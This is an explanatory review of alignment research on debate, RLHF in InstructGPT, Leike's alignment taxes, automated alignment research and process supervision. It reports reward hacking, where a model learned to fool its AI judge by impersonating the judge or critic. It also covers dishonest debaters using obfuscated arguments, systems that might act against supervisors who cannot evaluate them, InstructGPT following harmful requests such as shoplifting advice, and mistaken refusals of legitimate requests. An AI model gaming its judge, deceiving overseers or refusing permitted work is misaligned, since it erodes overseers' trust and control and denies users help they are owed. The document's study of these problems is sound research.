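# OpenAI alignment researchers on the cost of debate, RLHF and scalable oversight

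## 2018: Debate and the hope of matching unrestricted AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including on tasks where they cannot easily check the result. The alignment tax is any extra cost of aligning an AI system. The aligned model may be less capable, take more computing power or human labour to train, or reach the market later. OpenAI's Jan Leike sorted such costs into three kinds in 2022.

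The tax matters because developers compete. If a company trains its model with a safe method and the model is weaker or more expensive than a rival's trained without it, customers have reason to choose the rival's, and the company has reason to drop the method. Researchers therefore want safe methods to be competitive, meaning that they produce models about as capable and as cheap as those trained without them.

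Developers commonly train models on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work measured how this training affects a model's other abilities. RLHF becomes unreliable when people cannot tell a good output from a bad one, as with a proof thousands of pages long. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided.

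Debate is one of the older proposals for scalable oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI, and treated its cost as an open question.

### The debate game

Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win. Both agents can share the same weights, so a single model improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go.

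Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with two agents debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The agents pursue this one line of argument until the judge can settle the last point, without listing every consideration about beaches and weather. An agent who changes its recommendation partway through, for example to Hawaii, concedes the debate.

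Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training the agents to win pushes both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues said that whether it is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

### What a weak judge can check

Their theoretical case is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a model proposes a solution and the algorithm checks it directly, together they can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two debaters argue in front of the same algorithm, and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length,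 optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below 2^20, which is about a million. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together fix her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. Each round halves the disputed range, so after about 20 rounds a single number remains. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Doubling the original range adds only one round. If Alice's original counts were correct, Bob has no wrong half-count to point to and loses.

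The judge does very little work, but the debaters have to do much more. Alice has to know the counts, and the best method Irving and colleagues cited takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits, which is about a thousand steps for 20 bits and out of reach for 200. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much computation they need. Irving and colleagues called the complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE, but the arguments still gave them hope that debate could solve alignment "without sacrificing model strength". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats the step from PSPACE to real supervision as tempting but premature, and argues that any theory of scalable oversight should centre on learning.

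### What its inventors expected debate to cost

Irving and colleagues hoped that at equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing strategy, debaters would be "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI", by which they meant agents trained with no safety measures. Their main reason was that debate changes how the network is trained but does not restrict its design. This is fairly weak support, because two networks of the same design can differ a good deal in ability if one has used part of its capacity to learn to argue.

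They also pointed out that a trained model can save computation at test time by stating its answer without a debate. People need not judge every debate either, because a reward model trained on human verdicts can judge most of them. They expected the reward model to need less data than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

In Section 5.4 of their paper, "Will agents trained for debate lose performance?", they wrote that playing the debate game may take more model capacity than simply knowing the answer. If so, AI systems aligned through debate would be weaker than systems trained in other ways, and people would be less likely to use debate.

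They gave three reasons for hope. First, many ordinary reinforcement learning methods also train an auxiliary network that is not used after training. Second, looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think, so a strong model might learn to do it anyway, and the capacity would not be wasted. Third, people may not want answers that no one can explain, since a stronger model without something like debate could be too untrustworthy to use.

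Unlike the other reasons, the last one is an argument for accepting a tax if there is one. (Later OpenAI work called a related drawback the "legibility tax".) Irving and colleagues made the argument conditional on the delay being acceptable, and competition between developers puts that condition in doubt.

They also worried that a system might learn complex behaviour by playing against itself in a simulation only loosely connected to human goals. A simulation produces training examples much faster than people answer questions. Reward models narrow this gap, but the researchers thought competing with pure simulation "may still be challenging". Later evidence supports this worry. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, name training environments with automatically verifiable rewards as a core driver of recent AI progress, and such environments need no human judge.

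### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues ran one machine-learning experiment, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players, who could both see the whole image, took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones.

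| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to switch digits | Honest player wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Much of the result depended on making the liar commit to a digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, and can change which digit it argues for as the pixels are revealed.

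The rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% is evidence about honesty but not about competitiveness. Irving and colleagues assigned one player to tell the truth, and that player knew the answer from the beginning. Neither player was trained. Both were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore produced no debate-trained model to compare with an ordinarily trained one.

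### The honest debater's bill

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Beth Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). She and Christiano fixed a series of problems with the rules, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they could not fix the first serious one, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error neither side knows how to find.

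Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has been able to find. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two steps is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate, but they could construct arguments of the same type for all the physics questions they had been studying. In such a debate, the judge sees one side insist that a complicated argument is sound and the other insist that it has a flaw somewhere, and nearly every step the judge inspects looks fine.

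For such arguments, refuting the lie is harder than telling it. That undermines the central claim of 2018 and changes how much computation debate requires. Barnes and Christiano called the earlier hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that debate may let people verify arguments too big for them to follow unaided, but that these arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. A developer with enough computing power to check every step could have the debaters write out their full arguments and run an automatic checker over them, without any debate.

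In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, by then at Google DeepMind, sought to avoid the exponential work that the 2018 scheme could require of the honest debater. In their basic protocol, Alice writes out a computation, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that spot. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T grows. With a million steps, log T is about 20, so ignoring constant factors, the honest debater needs at most about 20 times as many steps as the computation itself, far fewer than an exponential number.

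The guarantee holds only if a person could, in principle, have checked the entire written-out reasoning and the debaters predict human judgements accurately. If those judgements vary at random, the number needed grows with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to small shifts in them. The scheme also loses one of the savings promised in 2018, because the debate still runs after training, though without human judges. Users trust Alice's output only as long as Bob reports no flaw.

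In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. In their protocol, the second debater assigns probabilities to the sub-claims and no longer has to name the false one. An honest debater can then win with computation comparable to its opponent's, provided that small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn the conclusion. Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on this protocol, with rewards matched to the theory's assumptions, and still reported misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails*.

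Li and colleagues have since shown how stability makes an argument easier to check. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when at most half do. She has then misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob checks one random paper from those she counted in favour, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, one false entry could overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is that fragile.

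If a random check catches a lie one time in ρ, and the argument has d levels of sub-claims, the debaters must run the protocol on the order of ρ^d times, and somewhat more for near certainty. With ρ at 4 and five levels, ρ^d is 1,024. By comparison, reading every branch of a five-level argument that splits 99 ways at each level would take about 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do better than the order of ρ^d runs if it treats human judgement as a black box. This sets a lower bound on one part of debate's overhead, but nobody can yet convert that bound into money or lost capability.

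Debate seems to need little human time by comparison. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge needs to read only 23 bits of a debate about a calculation that a circuit of about a million logic gates can perform. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and don't count the length of the transcript, so the result doesn't include the computation the debaters need. The second debater also adds computation, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single model proves its answer instead.

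### Measuring debate against ordinary training

Most experiments with language models have measured whether debate helps the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation. The study did not train a model on the verdicts, so the effect on capability remained unknown.

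The 2018 plan to save human time also depends on machine judges being good enough. The evidence on this is mixed, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives the less encouraging answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closest to measuring the tax. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics in three ways. In ordinary AI-judge training, a weaker, fixed model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) read each solution and decided the reward. In debate training, a critic argued against the solution before the same judge decided the reward. In the third, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the true one. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for ordinary AI-judge training, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on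 true answers.

Whether debate had an alignment tax here depends on the baseline. Debate scored 2.1 points higher than the AI judge alone, which is a negative tax because the safer method also performed better. It scored 2.6 points lower than training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues regard the AI judge as the realistic baseline, since a developer who had the true answers would use them. That is right for the tasks debate is meant for, but the result is less reassuring for mathematics and code, where true answers exist and developers use them.

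Debate's advantage over the AI judge is also larger than the two-point difference in peak accuracy. Without debate, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as training went on. By 30% of the way through, about nine in ten of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked.

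Debate took more resources to train, however. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so it needed more steps to reach its peak. Using separate networks for the two players would have doubled the memory. They list these overheads, along with more complicated software, but give no total. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early runs an unlimited critic won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text. The accuracy figures come from three runs without debate, four with it and one on true answers, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain debate's lead is.

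One promise from 2018 did survive, that debate would add work during training but not each time a user gets an answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only Alice's first response and discard the rest of the debate.

This measurement is partial because it covers one class of model on one kind of problem and includes accuracy but not computing power. Nobody appears to have published the fuller comparison proposed in section 5.4, which would give debate and ordinary training the same computing budget and test the resulting models on a broad range of tasks, including some with no answer key.

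## 2022: What RLHF cost in InstructGPT, and Leike's case for a low tax

Debate was still an experiment in 2022, but OpenAI was already selling models trained with RLHF, so its researchers could measure what RLHF cost in practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) retrained GPT-3 in three sizes to follow instructions and called the results InstructGPT. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of internet text. It often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it wrote more story prompts.

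### Three training steps and one formula

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict which of any two outputs they would prefer. In the last step, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted GPT-3 to score higher.

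Models trained this way lost some of GPT-3's abilities. The researchers' remedy was PPO-ptx, which adds a term to the quantity the model learns to maximise:

reward(x, y) − β · log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + γ · log p(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The model in training assigns y a probability p, and the supervised model from the first step assigns it a probability q. Training maximises the average over many prompts and passages.

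The reward is the reward model's score. The middle term is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, which discourages answers that the reward model overrates. With β at 0.02, the penalty is mild. If the model becomes 100 times more likely than the supervised model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the penalty about 0.09. A reward gap of that size corresponds to only a 52% predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Its weight, γ, is set at 27.8, or at zero in plain PPO.

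### How much ability came back

The largest models scored as follows on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and on translation. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | all |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
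| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |

On few-shot DROP, for example, plain PPO lost 7.49 points, and the added text brought back 5.56 of them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had mitigated most of the losses, which is fair for the first three rows but wrong for the last, where InstructGPT still scored 45% below GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 by 82.0% to 79.1% in the few-shot setting, so the tax there was slightly negative.

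Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the zero-shot shortfall on DROP. A 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the contractors scored 15.79, almost as low as PPO-ptx. The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement learning runs started from a slightly different supervised model. Answer format may also explain part of the shortfall. DROP is scored by overlap with a short expected answer, so a model can lose points for a correct reply if it uses a full sentence. With worked examples, which show the model the format to use, the shortfall was under two points.

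A stronger drift penalty was a simpler possible fix. The researchers tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pretraining text, penalising drift from GPT-3 itself, and raising the penalty coefficient β as high as 2, 100 times its usual value. At that setting, an answer that had become 100 times likelier would need a reward advantage equivalent to odds of 10,000 to 1 to offset the penalty. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

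Mixing in pretraining text reduced the loss of capability more effectively but doubled the training time. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model practised on. With four, the model often got worse at predicting ordinary text as training went on. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long.

### The compute bill and the total bill

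Ouyang and colleagues reported that training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest supervised model and 60 for the largest PPO-ptx model. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) Together, the two runs used 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that GPT-3's original training took. If computation was proportional to training time, about half of the 60 was used to preserve GPT-3's old abilities.

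Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, gave a larger figure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. The figures differ because they cover different costs. The 1.8% covers the final training runs of two models, and excludes the reward model, the smaller models, the trial runs and all human work. Leike also counted the software, the hiring and management of contractors, and the researchers' time, and compared the total with GPT-3's whole development cost.

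He added that most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model. A project that costs 10% as much as GPT-3 would cost only 1% as much as a model ten times as expensive. But he expected companies to spend more on aligning more expensive models, so the percentage might not fall that far.

### What customers got in return

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

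These preferences matter more to most customers than the benchmark losses. Contractors labeled about 57% of customers' use of the models as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. RLHF made the models much better for drafts and ideas but slightly worse at translating French.

The comparison with GPT-3 favours RLHF, though, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to be helpful. A competitor with no interest in safety could use the same method to make a better product, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data for that purpose. InstructGPT shows that RLHF has a low alignment tax when the aligned behaviour is also what the customer wants.

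The InstructGPT result is much weaker evidence about cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. During training, the researchers had contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the resulting models usually followed harmful instructions. One gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. A model that refuses such requests may also refuse legitimate ones by mistake, and the InstructGPT figures don't include the effect of those mistaken refusals.

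### Leike's three taxes

Leike divided alignment taxes into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is what a company spends on alignment, such as researchers' time, computation and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it.

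Researchers had usually measured the performance tax in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into money. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computation an aligned model needs, when it is used, to match the unaligned model's performance. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one (best-of-2), it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

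His second example was a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplied four by 10% and got a tax of 40%, but a reader pointed out that it should be 30%. The model uses four times the normal computation on a tenth of tasks and the normal amount on the rest, which comes to 130% of the original computation.

This measure suits companies, which can add the percentage to their running costs. It works only if extra attempts can make up the lost performance and someone can pick out the best one. Converting InstructGPT's loss on DROP into this unit would require knowing how its score would rise with more attempts, which Ouyang and colleagues did not report.

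On time-to-deployment, Leike wrote that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and that by late 2022 the company could produce "a pretty good model" in three months by reusing code and data. But he added that more capable models will at some point need new alignment methods, particularly AI help with judging work that people struggle to assess, and that speeding up the old process won't produce these methods.

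### When a tax is affordable

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, and over time many would leave one that cost 10% more. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Both rivals were more widely adopted, although he noted that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

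Leike thought automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work of alignment researchers, could bear a much larger performance tax because such a system has no customers to lose. If the research needed for each new model cost 1% of that model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, bringing the total to 11%. At 100 times the untaxed cost, the research would cost as much as the model itself, which is a lot but perhaps still affordable.

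The arithmetic works only if the tax on each new generation of models is not much higher than on the last. Otherwise, Leike warned, the taxes compound. He also considered a one-off search for an alignment method that works at any level of capability, for which the size of the tax would hardly matter as long as humanity could raise enough money in time. Delay matters in both cases, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind, and he expected that to be very hard to coordinate.

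### Five reasons for optimism

Leike had set out the wider strategy in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published on 5 December 2022. OpenAI planned to improve RLHF, use AI to help people evaluate AI, and eventually automate alignment research. He gave five reasons to expect this to work:

1. AI had developed in a favourable direction. A few years earlier, the likeliest route to advanced AI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch to win games, which would know little about human values.
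2. The goal was modest. OpenAI only had to align a system good enough to make more progress on alignment than people could.
3. Evaluating work is easier than producing it.
4. Researchers could measure their progress and improve their methods step by step.
5. Language models would become capable enough to do useful alignment research.

The first reason concerns the development tax. Leike thought that aligning game-trained agents "would be a lot of effort", so the move to language models reduced the work needed. The second explains why he could accept a high performance tax on the research system. He also insisted that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, whatever their experience with earlier ones.

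In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to pursue this plan. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computation to align more capable systems.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Much of the plan depends on the third reason, which resembles the 2018 hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Leike (2023) gave everyday examples in a February talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. It is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out in a large program is much easier than finding it. Leike accepted exceptions from cryptography, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, but he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

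He proposed to build on it in levels. At level one, people judge the work unaided. At level two, they need an assistant trained on level-one tasks, such as one that looks for bugs. At level three, they need an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on. He argued that even level two would be valuable, because it covers all research without flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out.

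OpenAI had some evidence for the first step. People found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. Leike called the effect subtle and hoped for a stronger one. He did not know how to tell when an assistant deserves trust on work that people can't check directly. A system might detect that its supervisors can't evaluate a task and then act without regard to what they want.

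The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 are a problem for level two as well, because no assistant can point to the flaw. One response is to reject anything reviewers can't check and ask for something clearer, and Leike's optimism post includes a rule of this kind. If reviewers had to reject nine proposals in ten, each usable one would take ten times the resources, which is about the tax Leike thought automated research could bear. But the rule doesn't help when reviewers wrongly believe they have checked a bad proposal.

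In the comments on *[Link] Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, one reader objected that alignment research involves philosophy, where people easily accept bad ideas and nobody understands well what progress consists of. Leike agreed that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy, and he wasn't sure that evaluation there is always easier than generation. He said an AI could write a manifesto that is persuasive and very hard to refute, whereas false claims about mathematics or data are easier to expose. But he doubted that preventing the worst risks requires solving many new philosophical problems. The reader replied that even a few could be a big problem.

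Another commenter distinguished a system's behaviour from its motives. Judging an answer may be easier for people than writing one, the commenter argued, but a system with bad motives could choose answers because they fool the judge. Leike agreed that motives matter. He thought much depends on where they come from, because researchers can test a reward model extensively, while goals that arise unseen inside the trained system are harder to examine. He remained confident about evaluating both reward models and behaviour.

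Leike's answer is stronger for RLHF as OpenAI used it in 2022 than for the research system he hoped to build. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of contractors who could usually judge the answers themselves. For research that people can't judge unaided, the reward model would miss the same flaws as whoever supplied its training data.

### Objections to the automated researcher

The same commenter asked how much of the work such a system would do. A tool that makes researchers 20% more productive would be welcome, but few people would call it a plan for solving alignment. A system that could replace researchers might need to plan strategically towards goals, which would make it more dangerous. Leike thought that whether it would depends on how training is set up. A system that proves one theorem at a time may plan well within each proof without optimizing for anything that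 happens afterwards.

*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* raises an economic objection. A system that can do alignment research can probably also make AI more capable, and companies have strong reasons to use it for that. According to the critique, OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. If a rival was only a few months behind, OpenAI could lose its lead by using the system cautiously.

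This objection weakens Leike's case for tolerating a large tax. The research system may have no customers, but the company that owns it does, and it can't use the system's chips for its next product while they are being used for alignment. Leike had allowed for lost time but gave less weight to the company's temptation to move the system to more profitable work.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, doubted that building a human-level alignment researcher, the first step, was any easier than the problem it was meant to solve, because the researcher would need such broad abilities that it would itself be an artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI would have to align before it could help. He also expected errors to accumulate. If one system aligns a second, which aligns a third, each inherits the flaws of the one before, and the supervisor is always less capable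 than the system it supervises.

Leike's condition was about alignment taxes compounding, and Mowshowitz objects that alignment itself may degrade in the same way. InstructGPT can't settle whether it does, because its human supervisors could mostly judge the model's answers. Leike has since told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because their models "aren't really superhuman yet".

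## 2023 and after: Process supervision, weak supervisors and the claim of a negative tax

Leike's plan needed supervision that would keep working after people could no longer judge a model's answers as a whole. OpenAI researchers published two experiments on this problem in 2023. In May they reported that checking each step of a model's reasoning had a negative alignment tax. In December they measured how much of its ability a strong model keeps when a weaker model supervises it.

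### Grading every step

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues compared the two on MATH, a standard set of competition math problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and reward models trained with each method then tried to pick a correct one.

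For process supervision, people labeled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels up to the first mistake. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite their wrong answers. Tests on smaller models suggested that choosing solutions this way made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

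The process-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. A ten-step solution scores 82% if every step gets 98%, but 17% if one of those steps gets 20% instead. The outcome-trained reward model gives a single probability for the whole solution. Majority voting, the simplest baseline, uses no reward model and takes the most common final answer.

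| Test | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| 234 recent exam questions, 100 solutions each | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Process supervision's 5.8-point lead over outcome supervision on MATH amounts to 29 problems. The exam questions came from American school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from a mathematics competition. All of them appeared after OpenAI had compiled the generator's pretraining data, so memorised answers can't explain process supervision's lead on these questions. The outcome-trained model did worse than majority voting on all three school exams and beat it overall only because of the competition questions.

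However, the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. The outcome-trained model's set was about ten times as large and sampled at random, while the process-trained model's set was mostly convincing but wrong solutions. To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. Their large process-trained reward model replaced the human labelers, labeling either each step or the solution as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking final answers automatically. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size.

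Single verdicts from the large model also gave better results than the automatic check. The automatic check marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out, so some of process supervision's lead over answer checking comes from catching these false positives. Process supervision outperformed both alternatives. Lightman and colleagues thought MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives and considered the large model's verdicts the more relevant baseline.

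### A negative tax compared with what?

Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Because process supervision also performed better, they wrote that it "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax" and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the web post on the same work, adds "at least in the math domain". Both versions state that it is unknown whether the result holds outside math.

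The baseline here is another reward model, and all the methods chose from solutions by the same generator. The experiment therefore shows that step labels make a reward model better at judging finished solutions. Leike's performance tax is the difference in performance between an aligned model and an unaligned one. To measure the tax, the researchers would have had to train one generator on step-by-step rewards and another on final answers, with the same computing budget, and compare the two.

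They chose not to train the generator with reinforcement learning. This matters because a reward model that chooses well among existing solutions may still fail when used for training. The generator can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

Process supervision also had a development tax. The researchers collected 1,085,590 step labels before filtering. If each label took a minute, that is about 18,000 hours, or roughly nine years for one full-time labeler. The final answers in MATH needed no human labels, because a program could check them. Lightman and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears where answers are hard to check, since a person judging a solution must look for its first mistake anyway. That is a good argument for using process supervision on such tasks, but their evidence that it performs better comes from mathematics,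 where a program can check the final answers.

The earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on grade-school mathematics and found similar error rates on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and their own to scale, because in their own small experiments a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. They also say that process supervision needed less data in the earlier study, while Uesato and colleagues call outcome supervision the "label-efficient" way to get final answers right. The two groups may be counting different things, since one solution with ten labeled steps is one example but ten labels.

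Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback in most other cases. Developers of reasoning models have largely followed the advice on outcome feedback.

### What later reasoning models used

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the first openly documented reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek scored the accuracy and format of each answer with fixed rules instead of neural reward models, because its researchers had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

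They had tried process reward models early on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, they abandoned these models because general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a retraining pipeline. They found the models good at ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

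DeepSeek described attempts it had abandoned and did not publish a controlled comparison, but its account still counts against the 2023 expectation that a negative tax would lead developers to adopt process supervision. DeepSeek wanted to train the most capable model it could and had no safety reason to avoid step labels. It chose to reward outcomes because this took fewer resources and was harder to game.

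For a later training stage, DeepSeek filtered the model's reasoning to make it easier to read. It sampled solutions from the model, discarded those whose reasoning mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs, and kept about 600,000 with correct answers. The filter did not check whether each step was right.

Later work has tried to reduce the cost of labeling. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, to train a step checker on 10,264 proofs, and compares it with a checker trained on PRM800K. Where formal checks exist, this method replaces much of the human work with computation. The other weaknesses are harder to remove. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in MATH and another standard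 problem set. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a step-level reward model is still a learned judge, so a model in training can game it just as it can game a learned judge of final answers.

### Does grading the reasoning make a model safer?

*Let's Verify Step by Step* calls process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer, and still does after the model is trained on it.

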